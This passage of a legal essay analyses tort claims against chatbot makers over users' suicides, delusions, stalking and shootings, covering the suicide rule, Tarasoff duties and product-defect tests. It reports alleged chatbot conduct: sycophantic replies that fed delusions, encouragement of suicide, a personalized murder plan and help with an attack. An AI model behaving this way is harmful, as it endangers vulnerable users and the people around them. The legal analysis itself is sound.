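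Whether the act was voluntary depends a good deal on who the user was. Youth does not automatically defeat the suicide rule, even though a 15-year-old can usually back out of a contract he has signed because of doubts about his judgment. In an opinion accompanying *Scott*, Justice Mungia mentions a 2013 Arizona decision that barred a father's claim over a child's death under the rule. A family must show that the particular child could not have decided otherwise, or did not understand what he was deciding. Sewell Setzer's last messages, which Rinkerman reproduces from Judge Conway's order, were about coming home to the character he loved. A lawyer could have argued from them that Setzer, who was 14, had not grasped what death meant.

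Mathias Habib's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT, and that the conversations convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. If so, the chatbot gave Mathias reasons to die. Under *Tate*, a boy who has reasoned his way to suicide looks more in control of himself than one seized by an impulse. A company would then have a better defense the more persuasive its chatbot had been, which is difficult to justify. A court could avoid that result by asking whether a 15-year-old could resist the reasoning, as well as whether he could follow it.

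The delusional adult fits the old exceptions best. A man who believes that he will survive his own death, or that a voice has ordered it, either does not understand the act or cannot resist it. But the defendant must have caused the delusion. Law360 describes a suit by a Californian who had bipolar disorder before he confided in ChatGPT and who survived his alleged suicide attempt. He would have to show that the chatbot caused the episode in which he lost control, or made a manageable episode unmanageable. The order of events in the chat log could matter a great deal.

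The company's first premise is strong when the person who died was a lucid adult. The torts scholar William Prosser, whom the California Court of Appeal quoted, thought that a person in full command of his faculties who finds life unendurable and kills himself makes a voluntary choice, which ends the defendant's liability. Justice Mungia disagrees in his opinion in *Scott*. He argues that a person in unbearable pain decides under duress, and that the law does not regard such decisions as voluntary. He compares the decision to signing a confession to make electric shocks stop, where the signer has a choice but not a free one.

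The comparison is too broad, though it is appealing. In the confession example, another person applies the shocks, while the pain that leads to a suicide may have nothing to do with the defendant. Mungia's rule would also make practically every suicide involuntary, although Washington lets some terminally ill adults choose an assisted death. Justice Gordon McCloud, who otherwise joined him, objected that he was replacing one blanket rule with another. She would have a jury decide in each case whether the suicide was voluntary. That seems the better approach for chatbot cases, where users range from children to middle-aged adults.

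Plaintiffs could also borrow from the law of contracts and wills, where courts set aside decisions made under undue influence. If a lonely man signs his house over to a caregiver who exploited his dependence on her, a court can undo the transfer even if he knew exactly what he was signing. Zane Shamblin's parents allege something similar about their son's isolation and dependence. The company would answer that friends, books and songs influence people too, and that an adult remains responsible for what he does with their influence. A court that accepted the analogy would need evidence of dependence and pressure, not just of extensive conversation.

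For all three users, slow harm is hard to describe as an "impulse", which suggests something sudden. A log of several months may show someone planning, postponing and changing his mind, and the company will present every delay as proof that he could have refused. The California Court of Appeal relied on a pension case, *Faber v. Board of Pension Commissioners* (1943), in which a man killed himself about nine years after his injury. He usually behaved rationally, but the court still held that he could have acted under an insane impulse when he died. So neither a long decline nor ordinary behavior during it rules out the exception. The exception depends on the user's state of mind at the end, and the plaintiff needs expert evidence about that.

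Even under the old rule, the second premise, that voluntary acts break the chain, is false when the defendant intended serious distress or had a duty to prevent the suicide. *Tate* also left open whether a defendant might be liable for a truly voluntary suicide that was a reasonably foreseeable result of his wrong. The court thought this arguable, since a foreseeable act by a third person usually does not excuse a defendant. The question matters greatly in the coordinated cases because a family that wins on it need not prove an uncontrollable impulse.

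Where the company's alleged wrong was dropping a protection against suicide, there is good reason to find for the families on whether the suicide broke the chain of causation. A watchman who sleeps through a burglary cannot excuse himself by saying that the burglar acted freely, since he was hired to stop burglars from doing so. The best argument on the other side is respect for the person who died. If other people must answer for his considered choices, they will have reason to watch and restrain him. Hart and Honoré, whose work underlies the NESS test, are the best-known defenders of the view that a free, deliberate and informed act cuts off earlier causes. Yet they treated persuading or inducing someone to act as a separate ground of responsibility, which does not depend on his act being unfree, so their theory offers a weaker defense to someone accused of persuading than to a bystander.

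A company that wins on both premises may still be liable for an illness that came before the suicide, because the suicide cannot break the chain of causation between the company's conduct and that illness. If Leah, the hypothetical user whose months of messages ended in severe depression, had later died by suicide, her estate could still claim for the depression, though that claim would be worth much less than one for her death.

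OpenAI has contested causation in *Raine* by saying that Adam told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). That history weakens any claim that ChatGPT created an uncontrollable impulse. But it may help his parents under the risk standard, because a company that learns of such thoughts during the conversation is in much the same position as the hospital in *Hunt*.

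### Whether words alone can be enough

A company may also argue that words, unlike a drug or a weapon, cannot cause a suicide. The highest court of Massachusetts rejected that argument in a criminal case, *Commonwealth v. Carter*. In 2014, Michelle Carter, 17, urged her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, 18, to kill himself. She did so only by text and telephone and was miles away when he died. In 2016 the court allowed prosecutors to try her for involuntary manslaughter. A judge convicted her without a jury in 2017, and the court upheld the conviction in 2019, accepting that her pressure on a vulnerable young man had overpowered his will.

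The trial judge's reasoning is less helpful to a plaintiff who alleges cumulative harm. Carter had been sending Roy messages encouraging suicide for about two weeks, and the judge thought they were reckless. But the judge regarded Roy as the cause of his own actions until Roy broke off the attempt and Carter told him to go through with it. The conviction rests on that instruction and on her failure to get help afterward. A civil jury might give the earlier messages more weight, because it need only find that they more likely than not contributed to the death.

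*Carter* also concerned a human speaker. She knew Roy and knew that he was in the middle of an attempt, and the judge could examine what she wanted and which danger she ignored. A chatbot has no mental state for a court to judge, and the complaints generally do not allege that an OpenAI employee was reading the conversation. A family suing OpenAI must therefore base its claim on decisions about design or monitoring, some of which the company made before the user typed anything. The causal chain then runs from those decisions to the model's replies, and then to the user's act. Carter's conviction also survived a free speech challenge, but the constitutional limits on punishing encouragement may apply differently to a company sued for damages.

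California plaintiffs do not really need *Carter* to show that words can injure. *Tate* cites civil cases going back to the 1940s in which people recovered damages for physical illness brought on by threats or accusations. In one, the court said it made no difference whether the wrongful conduct consisted of acts or of "mere spoken words alone". *Carter* adds an example of a court accepting, under the criminal standard of proof, that words caused a suicide. How much the words contributed remains a question for each case since, as AEI points out, many things influence a suicide.

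### Using California's ban on encouraging suicide

Massachusetts had no statute against assisting suicide, so its prosecutors turned to manslaughter. California does have such a statute, section 401 of its Penal Code, which makes it a felony to deliberately encourage suicide. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the four suits that base negligence per se claims on section 401 are *Lacey*, *Shamblin*, *Enneking* and *Ceccanti*. Judge Conway allowed a negligence per se claim in *Garcia*, but Rinkerman explains that it relied on a Florida statute against the sexual exploitation of children online, so the ruling does not show how a claim based on section 401 will fare.

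California's Evidence Code sets four conditions for negligence per se. The defendant must have violated a statute, and the violation must have proximately caused the injury. The injury must have resulted from the kind of event the statute was designed to prevent, and the victim must belong to the group it was designed to protect. If the plaintiff proves all four, the court presumes the defendant was careless, and the defendant may try to rebut the presumption.

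The last two conditions favor the families, since section 401 exists to protect people from being encouraged to kill themselves. The statute also counts against the suicide rule more generally, because imprisoning people for encouraging suicide is hard to reconcile with the view that the decision is always the dead person's alone. In *Tate*, the California Court of Appeal thought it perhaps significant that the legislature recognized a third person's responsibility for helping to cause a suicide.

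The first condition is the difficult one, because section 401 covers only deliberate encouragement. Fortune (2025) reports that the November 2025 complaints allege OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. Ignoring such warnings might be reckless, but it does not by itself show that the company wanted anyone to die. The families could argue that the model's replies were themselves deliberate encouragement and that OpenAI is responsible for them. A court would then have to attribute to the company a purpose that no person in it held. Zane Shamblin's parents have a second option, because they also plead California's manslaughter statute. Involuntary manslaughter does not require an intent to kill, but it does require a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence.

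Section 401 therefore does not help families who can prove only carelessness, though they need it most. They cannot show that OpenAI violated the statute, so they must overcome the suicide rule some other way. A family that could prove deliberate encouragement would already have a strong case under the rules for intentional wrongs, where the suicide rule gives a defendant little protection.

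## Violence against other people as an intervening act

In a suicide case, the person who acted is also the person injured, so a court may hesitate to hold anyone else responsible for his choice. That reason doesn't apply when a chatbot user attacks someone else, because the victim didn't choose the act and usually never saw the conversation. But the company can blame the attacker, and courts have long been reluctant to hold a negligent defendant liable for someone else's intentional act.

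### When a crime breaks the chain

Suppose a landlord ignores a broken lock on the front door of an apartment building, and a stranger walks in and attacks a tenant. The lock was there to keep such people out, so the attack is part of the risk that made it careless to leave the lock broken. Suppose instead that the landlord leaves ice on the steps, a tenant slips, and a passing thief takes her purse while she is on the ground. The ice is a factual cause of the theft, but leaving it there was careless because people could fall on it. The landlord is liable for her injuries but probably not for the purse.

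The third Restatement reaches these results in two steps. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else. Section 34 then applies the risk standard, as it does in suicide cases. If the landlord was careless only because he made a crime easier, that crime cannot excuse him.

Under these rules, most of the dispute between a victim and a chatbot company will be about duty and breach. If the victim proves that a careful company would have guarded against this kind of violence, the violence will rarely break the chain of causation. The company will therefore try to show that it had no reason to expect violence from this user, or no duty to act.

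### A radio contest and a school shooting

Two older cases about media and violence had opposite outcomes. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station broadcast the destinations of a disc jockey driving around the area in a red car and offered cash to the first listener who reached him and met a condition. Two teenagers who missed the prize at one stop raced him to the next at up to 80 miles an hour. They forced another car onto the center divider, where it overturned and killed the driver.

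The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station. The teenagers' recklessness did not break the chain of causation, because a race was the foreseeable result of the contest. The victim's family did not need a special relationship with the station, because the station had created the danger rather than merely failed to prevent it.

*James v. Meow Media* (2002) arose from a 1997 shooting in which 14-year-old Michael Carneal killed three students at a Kentucky high school. The victims' parents sued the companies behind video games, a film and websites, claiming that these had desensitized him to violence. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. Millions of people had played such games without shooting anyone, so the court thought Carneal's reaction too idiosyncratic for the companies to foresee. It held that they therefore owed the victims no duty, and that even if they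 had, his deliberate killings would have been a superseding cause. The court also noted that the companies had not known Carneal existed.

The station in *Weirum* had urged people who were listening at that moment to get somewhere fast, and it paid the winner. The companies in *James* had sold the same material to everyone and asked nobody to do anything. It also mattered that Carneal, unlike the teenage drivers, meant to kill. Intent is not decisive in principle, though, because the second Restatement applies the rule behind *Weirum* to crimes too, if the likelihood of the crime is what made the defendant negligent.

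In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court refused to extend *Weirum* to a recorded song because there was no "dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". A chatbot conversation is clearly a dynamic interaction with a particular person. Whether the chatbot urged the user to do anything depends on what it wrote. A chatbot company will also find it harder than a game maker to claim that it knew nothing about the killer, though a company can store someone's messages without knowing what they contain.

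### Information that the attacker used

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded at least five at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused, a student, Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty to murder. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* reports that Ikner had more than 16,000 interactions with ChatGPT over about 18 months. Reese Gourley, a wounded student, sued OpenAI in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

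Joshi's complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) contains three accounts of how ChatGPT contributed to her husband's death. She alleges that ChatGPT gave Ikner information he used in the attack, that it fed delusions that drove him to attack, and that OpenAI failed to design a product that would alert a person to the danger. A jury could accept any one of these accounts and reject the others.

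If Joshi bases her claim on the information ChatGPT gave Ikner, she must prove that it made a difference. OpenAI's spokesman told Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, that ChatGPT gave factual answers anyone could find in public sources and did not encourage harm. If Ikner would have found the same facts with a search engine a few minutes later, the answers were not a but-for cause. The complaint, as reported in CyberScoop's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI Foundation for negligence*, calls ChatGPT's unsafe condition "a substantial factor in causing the harm", but Florida's standard jury instruction also includes the but-for test.

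The facts alleged in Joshi's complaint also make causation harder to prove. She alleges that ChatGPT explained how to operate the gun Ikner tried first, but that this gun failed to fire and he killed her husband with another. She alleges that ChatGPT had told him about the second gun too, so she would have to connect those particular answers to the death.

Advice tailored to one person is easier to connect to a crime than facts from a manual. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT created a "personalized plan" for a North Carolina woman to kill her husband and escape punishment. No public website would have contained that plan, so OpenAI could not easily argue that she would have found it elsewhere.

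Even if an answer made a difference, liability requires that giving it was careless. Answering a question about a campus building is not careless unless something else reveals why the user is asking. Joshi therefore relies on the whole chat history, including talk of loneliness, suicide, extremism and earlier school shootings, which she says would have alerted "any thinking human" to an imminent plan. On the day of the attack, Ikner allegedly asked what would happen if there were a shooting at his own university and what would happen to the shooter.

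Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) replies that most people who consider suicide never shoot anyone, and that someone afraid of a shooting might ask what happens after one. It adds that nobody knows whether ChatGPT could draw on the earlier conversations during the later ones. Joshi has some evidence that it could, since she alleges that days before the attack it recalled Ikner's recent conversion to Christianity. But recalling one fact does not show that it had access to the whole history. Each topic has an innocent explanation, and the case for carelessness depends on how many of the topics came up together and when.

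In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting. It argued that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plan and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Timing helps OpenAI with the second argument because the most revealing questions allegedly came on the day of the shooting, which started just before noon. A warning based on them would have had to reach the police within hours. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow answered OpenAI's free speech defense in October. The court has not yet issued a reported ruling on dismissal.

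Some plaintiffs allege that OpenAI aided and abetted the attackers. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the state of Florida makes this claim about the Florida State shooter, among others. Aiding and abetting requires much more than carelessness. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected such a claim over an Islamic State attack in Istanbul because the social media companies had not consciously and culpably taken part in it. Helping one user with one plan looks more like participation than hosting a terrorist group's posts does, but a plaintiff still has to show that a person at the company had the required knowledge.

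### A delusion that supplied the motive

A plaintiff can also allege that the chatbot gave the attacker his reason for attacking. This is the main theory in the suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother and in *Doe v. OpenAI*, a stalking case that a woman filed in state court in San Francisco in April 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* reproduces much of her complaint.

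Doe alleges that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe that he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him. GPT-4o allegedly told him that helicopters were watching him. When people close to him urged him to see a mental health professional, he asked the chatbot, and it called him a "level 10 in sanity". He then used it to write clinical-looking reports that portrayed Doe as abusive and dangerous, sent them to her family, colleagues and clients, and eventually threatened to kill her.

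Under this theory, the plaintiff must prove that the chatbot created or worsened the delusion, which requires the same expert evidence as a claim by the user himself. She must then connect the delusion to the violence. Believing that he has cured sleep apnea gives a man no obvious reason to stalk anyone, so Doe needs chatbot replies in the log that turned him against her. Soelberg's alleged delusion already includes a reason for violence, because he thought his family was trying to kill him.

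The plaintiff must also show that violence toward others was among the risks that made the design careless. As Judge Seeborg noted in *Lyons*, that risk may differ from the risk of self-harm. A company could accept that flattery endangers unstable users and still deny that it had reason to expect a murder. The plaintiff would need evidence of earlier incidents, internal warnings or the user's own threats to show that the company did have reason to expect one.

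The delusion also weakens the company's argument that a free and deliberate crime came between its conduct and the injury. A court found Doe's former boyfriend incompetent to stand trial on four felony charges, including communicating bomb threats. But that finding concerns his ability to take part in a trial, so it does not establish his state of mind when he harassed her.

Joshi's complaint contains less support for her allegation about delusions than for her allegation about information. She alleges that ChatGPT flattered and emboldened Ikner, but the replies she quotes at length are mostly answers to factual questions. She also alleges that ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist.

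Doe faces a different obstacle. The Volokh Conspiracy doubts most of her claims because her injuries seem to be purely emotional, and negligence and product liability claims generally require physical harm. If her injuries are purely emotional, she could lose those claims even if she proves causation.

### A known danger that the company did not report or block

If the company knew that a user was dangerous, the plaintiff can claim that it should have told someone or ended the user's access, and she may not need to prove that the chatbot influenced the user. The clearest example is the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself.

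Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that OpenAI's systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account for gun violence eight months before the attack. The plaintiffs allege that trained staff read the conversations, found a credible threat to real people and advised telling the police, but that executives responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations influenced the decision. It closed the account without telling the police, and Van Rootselaar opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack.

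The plaintiffs' model for a duty to report is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his psychologist at a university hospital that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained the patient at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and about two months later the patient killed her.

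In *Tarasoff*, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. The duty comes from the therapist's relationship with the patient, so the victim need not have met the therapist. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court refused to require a warning where a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighborhood. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. A Florida appeals court declined in 1991 to adopt *Tarasoff* at all, which helps OpenAI in the suits over the Florida State shooting.

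In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI relies on these limits when it denies having a therapist's duty to warn, which it describes as a duty toward "a readily identifiable person", according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI has never examined its users or agreed to treat them. A threat against a school is more specific than the one in *Thompson* but less specific than a threat against Tatiana Tarasoff.

The number of users is another reason not to treat every chatbot company as a therapist. Suppose that 50 of 500 million users are planning an attack, and that software catches all 50 while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag about 50,000 innocent people, a thousand for every attacker. These figures are invented, but they show why a court should not require companies to report every flag to the police. The argument is much weaker once trained people have read the conversation and concluded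 that the threat is credible. A duty limited to that situation would preserve the main point of *Tarasoff*. OpenAI's stated policy is to notify the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Doe needs *Tarasoff* less because she accuses OpenAI of an act, restoring her former boyfriend's account. She alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's software flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed the account, and that the next day an employee reviewed the account, which contained the names of people he was targeting, and restored it. Her main claim about the restoration is negligent entrustment, the rule that makes someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk friend liable for the crash. This claim requires knowledge about the particular borrower, which the game makers in *James* did not have.

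The notice of abuse that Doe says she sent in November may also matter, because OpenAI allegedly promised "appropriate action" in reply. Someone who undertakes to protect another person can be liable if that person relies on the promise, so Doe would have to show what she would have done differently without it. OpenAI says it learned of the situation only on April 8, 2026, the day before she sued, and suspended the account at once. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The temporary order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

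A plaintiff who establishes a duty to report or block must still prove that doing so would have prevented the harm. The police in *Tarasoff* had the killer in custody and released him. The Tumbler Ridge families must show what the Canadian police would have done with a report in June 2025, and that the effect would have lasted until February. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and that her use fell by over 90 percent after she complained about updates in the fall and said she would switch to another company's AI. Those facts weaken a claim that ChatGPT drove her to violence, but they do much less to weaken the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, since the refusals are also evidence of what she was asking for.

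Doe has the easier task on this point. If OpenAI had left the account closed, her former boyfriend might have written to her family anyway or used another chatbot. But she alleges that GPT-4o let him produce long, authoritative-looking reports faster and in greater numbers than he otherwise could have, and the log should show which ones he made after OpenAI reopened the account.

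## Product, design defect and failure to warn

A strict liability claim can succeed even if the company took reasonable care, whether the injured person is the user or a stranger. Suppose the company behind Leah's chatbot had tested its memory feature thoroughly, and every expert it consulted had thought the feature safe. Leah would probably lose a negligence claim, but a jury could still find the design defective.

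Strict liability does not cover services, so a patient whose surgeon did everything properly cannot recover damages just because the operation went badly. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

### Whether a chatbot is a product

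In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after eating wild mushrooms they had picked using a guidebook. They sued the publisher in strict liability. The Ninth Circuit held that the printed book might be a product but the information in it was not. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a tool, like a compass, whereas the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. Although the case did not involve software, the court also remarked that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

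Under *Winter*, a chatbot's false statement about a mushroom is probably not a product defect. But most plaintiffs who allege cumulative harm complain more about software that flatters people and keeps them talking than about false information.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court ruled on a similar complaint in October 2023. Young people and their families had sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over features that allegedly made the platforms addictive. Kuhl held that the platforms were not products and dismissed every product liability claim, but let an ordinary negligence claim proceed.

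Her main reason was that courts had created product liability for buyers injured by mass-produced articles, who often had no dealings with the manufacturer and could not prove that anyone had been careless about an unexpected flaw. Social media users, by contrast, deal directly with the company, and these plaintiffs alleged the harmful features were deliberate. Kuhl also thought the usual tests for a defect assume a fixed product with a definite purpose. A grandmother may want a platform only for photographs of her grandchildren, while a business wants it for finding customers, and the algorithm adapts to both.

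Chatbot companies can use this reasoning, since a chatbot adapts even more closely to each user. Google asked a federal court on May 15, 2026, to dismiss the suit over Jonathan Gavalas's death, arguing that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). But a product can respond differently to each user without becoming a service, as a car does with each driver. A chatbot company also generally gives many users the same trained model under the same rules.

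Plaintiffs can also win without product liability. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should also treat such features as products.

A month after Kuhl's ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took a different approach to similar federal suits. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, she considered "whether the various functionalities of defendants' platforms challenged by plaintiffs are products", as National Law Review quotes her, and declined to classify whole platforms. Parental controls, for example, could qualify because they are comparable to childproof caps on physical goods such as medicine bottles.

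Under this approach, plaintiffs must specify which feature is defective. In *Bogard v. TikTok*, a magistrate judge in the same court dismissed parents' product claims against TikTok and YouTube in February 2025 because the parents had not clearly identified either the product or the defect, according to Dechert.

Judge Conway drew a similar line in *Garcia*. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. She put the missing age checks and reporting tools on the design side. Megan Garcia also complained about what the characters wrote about sex and suicide, but Conway let the design claim proceed because those exchanges were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

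Commentators disagree about how broad the holding is. Hilbert says that at least one decision, *Garcia*, treated an entire chatbot as a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes *Garcia* as a ruling about default settings, reinforcement loops and missing safeguards. Conway's phrase "so far as" supports the narrower reading.

Her causal reasoning is open to criticism. Any conversation on an app is "only possible" because of the app, just as the mushroom poisoning in *Winter* was possible only because someone printed the book. If making the words available were enough, every complaint about content would become a complaint about design. A plaintiff should have to show that the particular defect increased the danger. The lack of age checks could meet that standard, because checks might have kept a 14-year-old out of the conversation.

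Goldman rejects the distinction, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that its design is itself the developer's expression. Whether the Constitution protects design choices is a question about free speech. As an objection to product liability, the argument goes too far, because some complaints about design don't depend on what the chatbot wrote. For example, a parent could object to an app sending a child fifty notifications a night, regardless of their content.

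Conway also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, the language model behind Character.AI. Goldman fears that this would make anyone who supplies a model strictly liable for whatever other companies build with it. Under the narrower rule Conway applied, the component itself must be defective, or its maker must have substantially participated in integrating it into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that the two companies cooperated closely, so allowing her claim does not show that merely selling access to a model would be enough.

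None of these rulings binds the judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases. If that judge follows Kuhl, the plaintiffs will have to rely on negligence. If the judge follows Conway, they will have to separate the design of ChatGPT from its replies.

### The tests for a defective design

In California, a plaintiff can try to prove a design defect under either of two tests. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. In *Soule*, a case about ankles broken in a car crash, the California Supreme Court limited this test to situations that ordinary people can judge from everyday experience. They know that a car should not explode at a stoplight, but not how its frame should bend in a particular crash.

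The Raines rely on this test, and a jury should not need an engineer to decide whether parents expect a homework helper to encourage a child's suicide. OpenAI's assurances may also shape what people expect. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states suing the company cite the 12+ and 13+ age classifications it claimed for its app. Kuhl's point about varied expectations is less persuasive here, since people who want different things from a chatbot can all expect it not to make them ill. But jurors have little everyday experience to help them decide whether six months of stored memories should deepen someone's depression.

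The other test, called risk-utility or, in California, risk-benefit, compares the design's dangers with its benefits. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, how much that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product. Once a California plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

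The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability generally requires plaintiffs alleging a design defect to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Florida's Supreme Court declined to adopt that requirement in 2015. Plaintiffs will want to describe a safer design even where the law doesn't require it, because otherwise the jury has nothing to compare with what happened.

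National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that when generative AI summarizes a document, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level", why it chooses particular words. A plaintiff therefore cannot point to a faulty line of code in a language model. But she does not need to explain how the model works internally if she can show that different training or a different rule reliably produces safer behavior.

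Comparing rival products can help show that a better response was feasible. In tests by Peart and colleagues, some models handled gradually revealed distress far better than others, which is good evidence of feasibility in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about 2024 or early 2025, when the users in the earlier suits were talking to older models.

A company's later improvements can also show what was feasible. California courts admit evidence of them in strict liability cases. In federal court, where *Lyons* and *Gavalas* are pending, the rules generally exclude this evidence as proof of a defect, but a plaintiff may use it to show feasibility if the company disputes it.

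A design can fail the risk-utility test without having caused a particular plaintiff's injury. Suppose that 100 users of a chatbot suffer serious breakdowns in a year, and that a cheap change would have prevented 30 of them without causing any harm. A jury could easily call the existing design defective. But for an injured user picked at random, the chance that the change would have prevented her breakdown is only 30 percent. She would need evidence about her own case to raise that chance above 50 percent.

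### Five features that plaintiffs call defective

The complaints repeatedly criticize the same few features. A plaintiff who follows *Garcia* has to describe each defect without relying on what the chatbot said, and show that a safer version would have prevented the injury.

| Feature | The defect stated as a design choice | A safer design for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong or unwell | Training that penalizes false or harmful agreement |
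| Memory across sessions | The software carries personal details into later conversations | Memory that is off by default or expires |
| Human-like persona | The chatbot has a character, a voice and apparent feelings | A plainly artificial assistant |
| Engagement prompts | Notifications and closing questions draw the user back | No prompts late at night or after long use |
| No forced stop | The session continues after the user shows signs of crisis | A session that ends or passes to a trained person |

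Sycophancy is hard to separate from a chatbot's replies because an expert has to read them to measure it. But a sycophantic model may encourage one user's fear of helicopters and another's theory of physics, so the complaint is not about any particular idea. According to Hilbert, someone chose what the training would reward, and a plaintiff can challenge that choice. She can also show that a less flattering version was feasible, because OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after acknowledging that it was too sycophantic.

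To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that a franker chatbot would have changed the outcome, but a user who wanted agreement might have gone to another chatbot. The claim is stronger where the log shows that the user had doubts and the chatbot talked him out of them, as Doe's account suggests happened with her former boyfriend.

Memory is much easier to describe without quoting the chatbot, because it is a system for storing and retrieving information. In her Senate testimony, Megan Garcia (2025) objected to memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Turning memory off is clearly feasible, but it is far less certain to prevent serious injury, since memory made little difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Removing it could also make a chatbot less safe. If Leah mentioned suicide on Monday and asked for a recipe on Tuesday, nothing would prompt a chatbot without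 memory to respond carefully on Tuesday.

A human-like persona is partly design, such as a synthetic voice that exists whatever words it speaks, and partly expression, such as a declaration of love. A company could forbid its model to claim feelings, but that rule would govern what the model may write. Judge Conway still treated the model's human-like nature as an alleged defect when she allowed the component claim against Google. How much the persona contributed to an injury depends heavily on the user. Sewell Setzer allegedly fell in love with a character, and it is hard to imagine the same attachment to a plain search tool. Adam Raine began by using a general assistant for schoolwork, so his parents would have to show which human-like traits mattered to him.

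A court can judge engagement notifications largely by when and how often they appear. A question at the end of a reply can also prompt engagement, but it is more like content. For notifications, the log can provide unusually direct evidence of causation, because it may show whether a user came back after a notification or on her own.

Leah's invented score illustrates this. She falls ill if it passes 2,000, and each of her 150 sessions adds 20 points. Suppose she would have skipped 30 of those sessions without notifications. The remaining 120 would have given her a score of 2,400, so she would still have fallen ill. If she would have skipped 60, the remaining 90 would have given her a score of 1,800, and she would have stayed well. A company would respond that she might have opened the app later the same evening anyway.

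The chatbot's failure to end the conversation is the easiest defect to describe without relying on the chatbot's words, because it depends on what the user wrote. It is also fairly easy to show that ending the conversation was feasible, at least for the Raines, who say OpenAI once had a stricter rule. But Leah could have opened a new session immediately. The law may also have to weigh her safety against other people's, since cutting off a user who has nobody else to talk to could be dangerous. Transferring that user to a trained person would reduce the danger, but it would cost more and require someone to be available.

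Among these features, those easiest to separate from the chatbot's words tend to be the hardest to connect to the injury. Memory and the lack of a stopping mechanism cause harm mainly through the conversation that follows. Sycophancy and persona seem more directly connected to the injury, but they consist largely of text. Hilbert argues that when a chatbot encourages a suicidal child, "the speech is the harm", and that the law has no clear basis for separating product from speech.

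Plaintiffs can reduce this difficulty by challenging the features together. They could argue that memory made the flattery more personal, and that notifications brought the user back for more of it. The safer design would then have to change all three features, which makes it easier to show that the user would have been better off. But that design would also remove more of what other users like about the chatbot, which strengthens the company's argument under the risk-utility test.

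### Who would have read the warning

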